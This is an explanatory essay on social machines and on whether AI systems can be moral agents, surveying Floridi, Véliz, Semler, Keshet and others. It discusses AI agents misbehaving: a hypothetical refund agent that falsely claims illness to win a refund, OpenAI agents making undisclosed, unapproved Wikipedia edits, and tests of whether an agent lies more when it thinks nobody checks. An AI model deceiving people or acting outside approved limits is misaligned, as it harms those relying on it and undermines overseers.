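# Moral agency in social machines, their health, and the human models of mind that anchor interaction with them

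## What social machines, moral agents and cognitive anchors are

The term *social machine* has two meanings in research on computing and communication. In the collective sense, it is a system of people and computers that together produce something neither would produce alone. Wikipedia is the usual example. In the interactive sense, it is a single artificial system designed to interact socially with people, such as a chatbot, a digital assistant or a robot. These machines raise three questions. Can one of them apologise, promise or take blame as a person can, or does it only produce the right words? How can we tell whether a system like Wikipedia is thriving or dying? And why do people interact with machines by imagining a mind like their own, and when does this mislead them?

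### Systems of people and computers

The collective sense goes back to Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. In *Weaving the Web* (1999), written with Mark Fischetti, he imagined processes on the Web in which "people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". Others had used the phrase "social machine" before. *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the title of an 1846 scheme by a Captain William Allen for promoting virtue through public opinion, and notes that the novelist Norman Mailer later used it as an insult. But Berners-Lee's sense took hold in Web Science, which studies the Web as both technical and social.

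On Wikipedia, volunteers write and correct articles, and argue and sometimes fight over them, while the software hosts the work and shows everyone the current state of each page. Ushahidi, another example from Shadbolt and colleagues, shows how quickly such a system can form. During the violence that followed Kenya's disputed 2007 presidential election, a blogger proposed a website where witnesses could add reports and photographs to a map. The site went up within days. People sent in what they had seen by email and text message, and the software combined their partial accounts into a map that came to include violence no other outlet had reported.

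Systems that collect human input differ in how social they are. The test reCAPTCHA asks visitors to a website to prove they are human by reading unclear text, and Google then uses their answers to decipher the text. Few visitors know they are contributing to anything. Volunteers on Zooniverse, a site for scientific projects that need many observers, know they are contributing but can work without ever dealing with one another. Wikipedia's editors have to engage with each other because each is changing what someone else wrote. Shadbolt and colleagues think little is gained by studying reCAPTCHA as a social machine. This seems right for questions about apology and blame, since reCAPTCHA's users don't address one another, so there is nothing to apologise for and no one to apologise.

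The term "social machine" is still used, but Berners-Lee's division of labour fits some of these systems poorly. Wikipedia has long had bots, automated programs that maintain its pages. Smart, Simperl and Shadbolt, in *A Taxonomic Framework for Social Machines*, point out that some of them use machine learning to find and repair vandalism, which not long before had taken human insight. People who tag photographs on the image site Flickr are doing something close to filing. On PicBreeder, the software generates the pictures and people pick the ones they like, so the roles are nearly reversed. Smart and Shadbolt, in *Social Machines*, therefore drop the requirement about who does what. They define a social machine as a Web-based system in which people and technology both serve as "participant machinery" for some larger process. They call this definition provisional, and admit that researchers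 find it much easier to give examples than to agree on what the examples have in common.

The word "machinery" in that definition makes the people sound like parts. The 2019 book, which Shadbolt co-wrote, argues that people in a social machine are participants, not components, because they can leave and can use the system for purposes its designers never had in mind. This distinction matters later because only a participant can be to blame for anything.

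### Machines that interact

Communication researchers who study robots and chatbots use the term "social machines" differently. The clearest example is Jaime Banks, who in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021) asked 442 people in the United States to describe how humans might treat robots well or badly, and used "social machines" to mean the robots themselves. *Beyond the Command* (2021), from feminist research on science and technology, also calls a single robot a social machine.

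Apple's voice assistant Siri is a familiar example of a social machine. A telephone only transmits what people say, but Banks and de Graaf (2020) observe in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model* that Siri also generates messages, and that people respond to voice assistants more as they would to a conversational partner than to a tool.

*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) counts an action as social if it threatens or affirms someone's "face", a term from the study of politeness for, roughly, the standing that a person wants others to respect. A robot can threaten a worker's face by correcting them in front of colleagues, or affirm it by thanking them. Dolls and axes don't qualify as social agents, however attached to them people become, because they cannot adjust what they do to the person in front of them. The definition deliberately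 sets a low bar by leaving out intentions, motives and knowledge, so classing a machine as a social agent leaves every question about its moral standing open.

The two senses developed largely separately, partly by choice. Hendler and Mulvehill (2016), in *Social Machines*, tried to connect them by describing computers as changing from passive sources of information into active participants in social life. Shadbolt and colleagues considered and rejected that extension, arguing that the ability to handle a social situation does not mean a machine is made up of social relations, as Wikipedia is. The wider fields are divided in much the same way. According to Banks and de Graaf, researchers studying communication *through* machines have tended to neglect communication *with* them. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, add that researchers who do treat machines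 as actors mostly examine how the machines think and decide, and seldom how they behave in groups with people.

### AI agents in online communities

That separation has become hard to maintain because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now appear inside the collective machines. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record, describes an investigation by the nonprofit behind Wikipedia into agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit found that the agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages, though the edits never went live, and had made other changes that would have turned a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from elsewhere. Wikipedia allows bots only if their operators disclose them and the community's editors approve them, and these agents were neither disclosed nor approved.

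In another case from 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers banned an AI agent, which then published complaints about its treatment. Gizmodo reported that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction but conceded that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it. The agent is a social machine in the interactive sense, since it talks to people and protests what they do. It was also trying to take part in Wikipedia, which is a social machine in the collective sense. The research on either sense alone doesn't fully cover such a case.

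Some communities consist mostly of agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analyzes Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, as a society without human participants, and predicts that sites where people and agents mix will soon follow. By the standard of Shadbolt and colleagues, a network with no humans would hardly count as a social machine unless one could explain how it came to be that way. It is doubtful that Moltbook is such a network, since Gizmodo describes many of its posts as the work of bots acting like people on their owners' instructions.

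*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares gossip in an agent community with gossip on a human forum. The agents passed judgment on absent third parties, and their gossip had some of the same informational and norm-related features as human gossip, but it showed less sign of the back-and-forth in which people negotiate a judgment. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reviews research on agents in human groups and notes that it is still thin. In one experiment it cites, a participant spoke of an AI group member as something one could wrong: "I felt bad after we ignored her".

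### Moral agents and moral patients

In philosophy, a *moral agent* is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for it. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, and to whom they therefore owe moral consideration. Most adult humans are both. Babies and puppies, the examples in *Robots As Intentional Agents*, are only patients, because they can suffer and so deserve protection, but nobody holds them morally responsible for what they do. It is harder to find examples of agents that are not patients, but a business firm may be one, and so might a machine that could act wrongly but could not suffer.

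What it takes to be a moral agent is a matter of dispute. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, quotes a demanding definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma. On this definition a moral agent must

- be an agent in the first place;
- be capable of free choice;
- be capable of deliberating about what it ought to do;
- understand moral rules and apply them correctly in ordinary cases.

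A thermostat clearly doesn't meet these conditions. A current chatbot can apply moral rules to ordinary cases in writing, which goes some way towards meeting the last condition, but it is much less clear whether it understands those rules or can choose freely. Other philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, would change the definition instead.

Being a moral agent or patient is different from being perceived as one. For patients, Banks distinguishes three questions: whether a robot has the properties that would make it a patient (such as a capacity for pain), whether people ought to give it moral consideration, and whether they in fact see it as deserving any. The first two are at least partly philosophical, and a survey can answer only the third.

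*Perceived moral agency* is likewise the moral agency that people ascribe to something, whether or not it has any. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024) records a questionnaire that Banks developed to measure it. Experiments in this area usually measure perception. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, partly on their capacity to do right or wrong. Those ratings are evidence about the raters rather than the chatbots.

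### Causing harm, being responsible for it, being answerable for it

Something causes a harm if it brings the harm about, as a falling branch can. It is responsible for the harm if others may fairly blame it or hold it liable for putting the harm right. It is *answerable* for the harm if others may demand its reasons and it is open to revising them if they turn out to be bad.

Causing harm, being responsible for it and being able to explain it do not always go together. If a dog gets out and bites the postman, the dog caused the injury, but it cannot explain or reconsider its reasons. The owner is responsible and can answer for having left the gate open. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint can give an excellent reason for doing so and deserves no blame. A reckless driver who dies in a crash was responsible for it, but no one can now ask the driver to explain it.

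People tend to confuse these when they discuss machines. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) presents a design for software that reasons about ethics. To settle responsibility, it stipulates that the user may name a person, a family or a business as the agent whose action is in question, but never the machine. This is partly because of a worry that blaming a machine has no effect, since it does not care about imprisonment or even disassembly. The rule is a sensible way to keep a human responsible, but it does not settle whether a machine can be answerable. A person who didn't care about any punishment could still give reasons and change them on hearing a good objection. A machine might likewise be indifferent to penalties without being unable to answer, or unable to answer without being indifferent to penalties.

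The banned Wikipedia agent's edits caused the trouble. Jacobs, who ran the agent, is the obvious candidate for responsibility, and the admission about the complaint strengthens the case. The agent's answerability is harder to judge. The editors could have asked it to explain its edits, and it would surely have replied, but the reply might not have stated the reasons on which it had acted, and a good objection might not have changed what it did next time.

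### Two kinds of anchor

People who meet an unfamiliar machine want to know what it will do and what its behaviour means, so they start from the model they know best, the human mind. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* traces the habit of ascribing human traits to AI systems to this wish to understand, predict and relate to them. The habit does not depend on a false belief, since Jackson and Williams recount research dating from the 1990s in which people applied rules of politeness to computers while knowing that computers have no feelings.

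A *cognitive anchor* is the familiar model of mind that a person starts from when predicting or interpreting a machine. The phrase is not a settled technical term. Researchers more often write about anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to nonhuman things, or about mental models, which are people's working pictures of how a system behaves and why. "Anchor" is a useful term because it allows for a person starting from the human case and then correcting for the differences, well or badly.

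Not everyone thinks the human case is the right place to start. *Beyond the Command* urges designers to treat social machines as "others", a category distinct from both humans and animals. This is coherent as design advice, but it is less obvious what a person talking to such a machine for the first time would use to make sense of it.

The word has a second use, which concerns standards instead of predictions. A *normative anchor* consists of the people who set the standards for an exchange and are responsible for it. On Wikipedia these include the volunteer editors, who decide which bots may edit, and the operators, who are supposed to disclose their bots. The two anchors are independent. An editor can block an unapproved bot without any view about what, if anything, goes on in its mind. Someone using a companion chatbot may find the human model a good guide to what it will say next without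 knowing who decided how it should behave or who would have to answer for it if its advice did harm.

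## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

If a machine could be a moral agent, it might share responsibility for what it does with the people who built or deployed it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be one, largely because they set different conditions for moral agency. Some look only at how a system behaves, while others require feelings, an understanding of right and wrong, or the ability to commit to something.

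These conditions are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a passenger oversleeps, misses a flight and asks an AI agent to get the money back. The agent looks up the airline's rules, plans its steps and fills in the claim form online. The rules allow a refund only for illness, so the agent writes that the passenger was ill. When the passenger finds out and asks why, the agent replies that it put getting the money ahead of telling the truth, that this was wrong, and that it won't do it again. The case is invented, but current agents could do everything in it. A person who acted this way would have done wrong and have to answer for it.

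### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the least demanding conditions. They wanted to discuss the good and evil that software does without first having to settle whether it has a mind. For them, a system is an agent if it is

- interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus;
- autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without a stimulus;
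- adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features an observer chooses to look at. To judge the agent morally, the observer sets a threshold on those features. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

An airline clerk might check the refund agent's forms against the facts, count the false statements, *f*, in each form, and set the threshold at *f* = 0. If the agent submits 200 forms and just one contains a single false statement, the agent is evil at this level. This is a severe standard that few people would meet. A manager at the company that sells the agent might check only whether each claim was submitted before the deadline. If all 200 were, the same agent is good at the manager's level.

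The choice of level can decide whether the system is an agent at all. At the clerk's level, the refund agent looks adaptable because it words its claims differently after a few refusals. An engineer who can see inside it may disagree, because the numbers that make up a language model usually stay fixed while people are using it. The change is in a file of notes about earlier refusals, which the model now reads before it writes. At the engineer's level, the rules never changed, so the system isn't adaptable and doesn't qualify as an agent.

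A defender can reply that some levels suit a purpose better than others, and that the clerk's is the right one for deciding whether to trust the forms. That seems fair, but the clerk had to decide that false statements matter before setting a threshold on them, so the method makes a moral standard precise but doesn't supply it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels for a different purpose, to show how human moral agents differ from computers. It also raises the question of whether designers remain responsible for a program that rewrites itself.

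Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a more basic objection. Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for a good or evil if the agent is its source, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentions. Véliz thinks the two should not be separated, because calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target for praise or blame. On Floridi and Sanders's view, the refund agent is an evil moral agent that nobody should hold responsible, which is odd. Their "accountable" means roughly what most people mean by "caused the harm."

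The verdict would change if a log of the system's behaviour showed that the forms contained no false statements, or that the system could not change its own rules at the chosen level. Being able to check the verdict this way is useful for anyone who has to monitor thousands of agents. But other writers offer ways to keep this benefit without calling the system a moral agent. Brey (2014) prefers the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications. The airline could use this term to mark the refund agent as something that needs watching, while leaving open whether anyone can blame it. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue against looking for one sharp line between agents and everything else. They would study the aspects of agency separately, and in degrees. The refund agent might then score high on planning and low on control over its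 own aims, and one could ask which of these matters for a given question.

### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

People who deny that machines can be moral agents usually argue that machines aren't conscious. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma gives two general conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. For example, someone drugged by another person into an uncontrollable rage has not freely chosen to lash out. Knowing right from wrong means understanding moral rules and applying them correctly, much as in Himma's definition of a moral agent.

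Neither condition mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that both require it, because praise, censure and punishment make sense only as responses to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. The refund agent does fairly well on knowing right from wrong, since it can say which rule it broke and why the rule applied, but there is no good evidence that it felt ashamed. Still, Himma's argument relies on an inference from how we respond to wrongdoing to what wrongdoing is, and that inference needs more support. There may be no point in shaming a machine that can't feel shame, but this doesn't settle whether it did wrong.

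Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. A zombie could do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because a moral agent has to govern itself by reasons and answer to others, and both require sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave.

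Véliz bases this on the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally, and that one also needs to care. A machine that feels nothing may store a list of values and their weights, but on this view it doesn't value anything, so it can't act for a moral reason. Véliz regards algorithms as partial zombies, which match us in some tasks but feel nothing.

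Some of Véliz's examples are dated. She wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. She had in mind systems such as those that find poor people to whom expensive, low-quality colleges can advertise, and these certainly could not consider whether this was right. But a language-model agent might well have left out the false claim if the passenger had said beforehand that it might cost another customer a refund. Véliz could answer that the remark would work on the agent as an instruction, which is what she says about a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. One could partly test this by seeing whether the agent drops the claim when it discovers such a fact by itself and nobody has told it to care.

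But no result of that test would change Véliz's verdict, because a zombie would pass as well. Only evidence that the machine feels would change it, and she places the burden of proof on those who claim that it does. She also suspects that feeling may require a body like ours. The requirement of feeling is the hardest part of her position to defend, because it makes a machine's moral agency depend on a fact that its conduct can never reveal, however well it reasons and however consistently it acts on its reasoning.

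Véliz also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, those who design, sell and supervise them may escape blame. She is right that people will be tempted to shift blame this way, but that is a reason to assign blame carefully and doesn't show that no machine could deserve it. Blaming a machine also need not make anyone else less responsible, just as someone who hires a burglar is to blame along with the burglar.

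### Acting for moral reasons without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to Véliz by name. Semler does not lower the bar as Floridi and Sanders do. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, and she names four capacities that this requires:

- acting intentionally;
- having moral concepts;
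- responding to moral reasons;
- understanding morality.

She then argues that something could have all four without phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. A moral agent does need access consciousness, meaning that its memory and reasoning can use the information it holds, but a philosophical zombie would have that.

Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. Wanting something often comes with a feeling, but a lecturer can want a marker to write on a whiteboard and feel nothing in particular about the marker. Semler's argument requires only that some beliefs and desires lack feeling, because she is arguing that intentional action is possible without feeling, not that our own actions lack it.

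Semler argues that an entity that had never felt pain could still understand moral concepts such as pain well enough to work out its obligations. It would not know how pain feels, but it could know that those who feel pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler points out that we, too, usually think about other people's pain from the outside.

Responding to moral reasons involves noticing what matters, treating it as counting for or against an action, and being ready to act differently if the reasons change. Semler describes a man choosing between two ways home, the quicker of which would injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander and still not count the injury as a reason to go the other way. Feelings often help people do all of this, but they also mislead, as when self-interest makes the right thing harder to do. Semler concludes that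 feeling is one way to pick up moral information and that there could be others.

She uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

Véliz claims that we need *some* experience of pleasure and pain, from which we can work outwards to pains we haven't felt. A person who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with someone in labour. Semler doubts that this small amount of experience explains our moral understanding. She argues that having been sad doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and that nobody can imagine being an octopus, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz also treats psychopaths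 as evidence that intelligence without moral feeling is not enough for moral agency. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or may have wider problems in governing themselves.

This argument remains unsettled. Everyone in Semler's examples who understands an unfamiliar kind of suffering has suffered in some way, so the examples can't show that understanding is possible with no experience at all. She admits this, and calls her claim partly speculative because no such being exists yet. But Véliz needs to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt a little pain would be. Without that explanation, the requirement that moral agents be conscious rests mostly on intuition. Semler also concedes that some theories of responsibility treat emotion as central, and people who hold them will not be convinced.

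In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally. She reaches this conclusion whether having beliefs requires the right patterns of behavior or the right internal representations. She also finds that these systems respond poorly to moral reasons and lack moral understanding. The thesis is about language models and systems that learn by trial and error. Agents have become much more capable since it was written, so its verdict may need revisiting for newer systems such as the refund agent, even if its conditions for moral agency are right.

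If beliefs are a matter of behaviour, it would be evidence of belief if the refund agent kept to a plan over days and changed it sensibly when it learned something new. To test its understanding, one could ask it why the false claim was wrong and then vary the case, so that the passenger had stayed behind to help an ill relative, or the airline had misled the passenger first. Good answers would be a start, but they would not be enough, because the agent explained perfectly well why lying was wrong just after it had lied, as people also do. Its ability to explain the rule would also have to influence what it does when it fills in the next form.

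Semler's thesis also distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, which can also be responsible for those acts. Under this distinction, the airline could say that a machine had done wrong without blaming it. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, though, Semler thinks current systems fall far short of both kinds of agency.

### Sampling and choosing

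In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues against machine moral agency from how language models produce text. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that when the refund agent reaches the reason for the missed flight, "illness" has a probability of 0.6, "traffic" 0.3 and "oversleeping" 0.1, and the draw gives "illness". If the passenger had run the agent again, it might have told the truth. Keshet argues that the agent would not have *chosen* its answer either time.

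His argument runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and do not own their actions.
5. So language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

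Keshet uses a thermometer to explain what it is for a thought to mean something to its owner. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't *is* mistaken. Philosophers call the thought's meaning intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Keshet holds that a language model's output has only derived meaning. To readers, the refund agent's "it won't happen again" resembles a promise, but in his view nobody has committed to anything.

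Randomness matters less to this argument than it may seem. An engineer can set the software to take the most probable token every time. The refund agent would then write "illness" on every run, but Keshet would still not say that it was choosing. Software that draws tokens at random can also respond to reasons. If the passenger had mentioned that the airline pays refunds out of a fund for sick travellers, the probability of "illness" might have dropped from 0.6 to 0.01. The software would still draw the word at random, but the probability would have dropped because of what the passenger said.

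Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if it has causes, as long as it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says that language models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. This describes how a model works, but it doesn't settle whether the model responds to reasons. People respond to reasons even though their brains run on electrical and chemical signals. To find out whether a statistical process can too, we have to look at what changes its output and how.

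*Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, and that anything with the right organisation could have one. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good answer to someone who judges by outputs alone, but functionalists also care about how a system gets from inputs to outputs. To answer them, he needs the stronger claim that no organisation of a language model could give its states meaning. He relies on John Searle's 1980 argument that following rules for handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them, and Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no connection to the world.

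Harnad's point applied most strongly to models that learned from text alone. Some models now also take in images and sound, but Keshet answers that they still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. That is a limit of current performance, and it could stop being true. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict human text, but developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model's own past outputs have therefore helped shape it, though it doesn't follow that the model owns its actions.

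Keshet's strongest argument concerns commitment. He imagines a model that generates a statement that people ought to keep their promises, later generates a justification for breaking them, and can neither reconcile the two nor treat either as binding. The refund agent may be like this. If it starts the next job with no record of its assurance to the passenger, that assurance cannot affect what it does. If it keeps a record, declines to lie a month later because of it, and loses the refund as a result, that looks much more like keeping one's word. Keshet does not say whether this would be enough. He offers no test for whether a state means something to the system that has it, so he could treat any amount of this behavior as simulation. That makes it hard to know what evidence would change his mind, which an account of responsibility ought to make clear.

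### Robust commitment

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, propose a test based on the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people count as free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what would make one's life go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could in principle have both powers without feeling anything, and that it would then be a person in Rawls's political sense.

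Personhood in this sense requires more than moral agency. It includes a sense of justice, understood as a general ability to judge and act by moral norms, which is close to what Semler requires. It also includes a conception of one's own good, which gives others something to respect. A machine with only a sense of justice could owe others a justification for what it did, but nobody would owe it one. Only the sense of justice matters to whether the refund agent can answer for its lie.

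The difficult word in Rawls's definition is "from". People can act *in accordance with* a rule because it suits them for now, or they can act *from* it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls was concerned with reliability rather than inner feeling. People who comply only when it benefits them are a danger to others because they will stop complying when circumstances change. Acting from a principle then means sticking to it across the whole range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit them.

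This is easier to test in a machine than in a person, because testers can run the same machine through many versions of the same situation. Suppose they give the refund agent 100 claims that it believes the airline will check and 100 that it believes nobody will check. If it lies in 2 of the first hundred and 40 of the second, its honesty depends on the risk of discovery. If it lies in 2 of each, its commitment to honesty is imperfect but doesn't look strategic. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, however, that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

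Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also suggest looking inside the model. Researchers have found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always cause what it then does, and that they can sometimes tell from its internal workings whether it did. This matters for the refund agent's explanation that it had put the money ahead of the truth, which might be accurate or might only be a plausible thing to say afterwards. If researchers can detect when a principle plays no part in an action, they may also be able to detect when it does. They add that nobody can demand certainty here because, as Immanuel Kant observed, people can't be sure of their own motives either.

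Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite recent work on whether machines could have some mental states without sentience, although their central claim does not rely on it. Some philosophers think that desiring something partly consists in being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of it, which would exclude a machine without feelings. Others think it is enough to be disposed to bring the thing about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on leading theories of the second sort, AI systems may have beliefs and desires. Simonelli defends the view that understanding consists in making the right inferences, which a machine could do without feeling. Beckmann and Queloz argue that what researchers have found inside language models is incompatible with the view that the models merely imitate patterns of language. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set aside the many replies to this work. The work is better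 evidence that respectable theories allow machines to have beliefs and desires without sentience than that any machine has them.

Keshet requires that a machine's states mean something to it, which is a contested claim about the nature of minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave such claims out of their account, following Rawls, who wanted citizens to be able to agree on who counts as a person without first agreeing on them. Rawls's aim is a good reason for a government not to make feelings a condition of citizenship. But it gives Keshet and Véliz no reason to change their minds about what commitment or moral understanding is, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar sensibly don't rest their whole case on it.

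Their account of commitment has a weakness. They suggest that several mechanisms could play the part that motives play in people, including training, written principles, and internal software that monitors the agent and blocks actions that break the rules. Training may be comparable to upbringing, but blocking seems different. If a filter deletes the word "illness" every time the refund agent writes it, the airline will receive only honest forms, but the agent will still be trying to lie. Counting the filter as part of the agent doesn't help, because a thief under permanent guard would then be honest too, provided that we counted the guard as part of the thief. Reliable behaviour is evidence of commitment only if it comes about in the right way, and the emphasis on reliability was meant to avoid asking how the behaviour comes about.

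Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that today's agents have the two moral powers. They credit current models with considerable skill in moral reasoning, but doubt that a language model alone could ever have these powers, or that the memory and tools developers now attach to it are enough. Moral powers have to last, so it is unclear that a model that runs for a few minutes could be a person, though it might conceivably feel something in that time. They expect that developers would have to build such capacities deliberately. The refund agent has no settled aims beyond its current task, and one lie shows little about its dispositions either way. If it stayed honest over a long period despite temptation, and there was evidence that honesty guided its behavior, that would be a reason to reconsider.

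### Relations and practices

All these philosophers assume that moral agency depends on what the machine is like. Coeckelbergh (2009) proposed discussing artificial *performance* instead of artificial intelligence, which directs attention to how machines act and appear when they interact with people. David Gunkel goes further. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar summarise his view, moral status doesn't depend on any property, including sentience, and we should start from how we respond to others and take responsibility for them. Because this view is about moral status, it bears most directly on whether a machine is a moral patient, and applying it to moral agents takes a further step.

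On a relational view, the refund agent's standing would depend partly on its place in the exchange. The airline's staff treat it as a party to the dispute if they argue with it, complain to it and accept its corrections, but not if they treat the form as the passenger's own. Changing the verdict would require evidence about how people treat such agents and whether they continue to do so once they know them better. People's treatment of the agents has the advantage of being observable, and it explains why the same program might count for more in one setting than another.

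People can be wrong about what they are dealing with, so treating a machine as a moral agent may not make it one. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, objects that even when social relations with machines have changed, there is still a question of what states a given machine can actually undergo, whatever the appearances, and he regards this as a matter for scientific inquiry. The objection is stronger when someone profits from the appearance. If being treated as a moral agent were enough to be one, a company could make its product a moral agent by giving it a more apologetic manner. Symons and Abumusab expect market pressure to produce systems that exploit weaknesses in human social psychology, and they conclude that common sense is a poor guide to agency in such cases.

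Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe propose asking which practices we should adopt towards machines instead of arguing about what machines are. For the refund agent, this raises several smaller questions. Should the airline be able to demand an explanation from the agent, or only from the passenger? Who should repay the money? Should the agent be allowed to submit claims again, and who should decide? Evidence about results can help answer these questions. If explanations from agents led to fewer false claims, that would be a reason to require them, but there would be a reason not to if they mainly helped companies avoid blame.

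Véliz finds it unsatisfying to give up asking whether machines are truly moral agents. She argues that the question is practical, because if machines are not moral agents, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do. This partly supports Behdadi and Munthe, since an airline can make the passenger repay the refund without a theory of moral agency. But some practices depend on what the machine is. Véliz says locking a robot in a cell would be a show, because a thing that feels nothing and values nothing cannot be punished. Whether a machine can apologise raises the same difficulty.

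Delegation may be another such practice. In her thesis, Semler argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to current AI systems, even when their answers are accurate and reliable, because this replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. If she is right, a company that wants an AI agent to decide which customers deserve a refund on compassionate grounds would need to know whether the agent can act for a moral reason, as well as how often it decides correctly.

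## What apology, promise and blame require of a speaker

People get information from thermometers, timetables and recorded announcements without supposing that these have minds, but an apology or a promise seems to require more of its source. When the refund agent tells the passenger that lying was wrong and that it won't lie again, it may have apologised and promised, or it may only have produced the sentences people use to apologise and promise. Philosophers usually approach this question through blame, because an apology is normally a reply to blame.

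### Blame as a message

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) begins with the fact that people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it much less. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us.

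Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. An excuse, such as "she was pushed" or "she didn't know", shows that the injury did not come from ill will, but we could still resent the same person on another occasion. An exemption, such as "he's only a child", means that resentment is the wrong response to this person. If Microsoft's chatbot Copilot gives a wrong answer, pointing out that it relied on an out-of-date website is an excuse, while saying "it's only a chatbot" is an exemption.

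Strawson thinks we take an "objective attitude" towards people we exempt from blame. We manage, treat, train or avoid them. We may fear or pity them, but we can "at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason" with them. We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, when dealing with them becomes a strain. Many people who use chatbots seem to switch between reasoning with the chatbot and managing it. They argue with it about its mistake, then open a new conversation in the hope of a better answer.

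On his account, asking for forgiveness means partly admitting that one's action showed an attitude others could properly resent, and partly giving up that attitude for the future. A speaker can therefore apologize only if they had an attitude to disown. If Copilot had no attitude to the user when it gave the wrong answer, it can only take back the answer.

Later philosophers developed this into the view that blame is *moral address*, a message to someone as a responsible agent. Gary Watson called the reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication" and argued that a moral demand makes sense only if the person who receives it can understand it. Stephen Darwall added that such a demand gives its target a special kind of reason to act, which depends on the speaker's authority to make the demand and the target's accountability to the speaker. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally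 Responsible Agency*, sets out the argument that these views share:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone whom others can sensibly blame.
2. Blame is a message addressed to the wrongdoer in particular.
3. Only someone who can give the response that a message seeks is a suitable person to address it to.
4. Blame seeks guilt, which the wrongdoer expresses by apologising and making amends.
5. Feeling guilt requires moral competence, the ability to appreciate what is morally important in a situation.
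6. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

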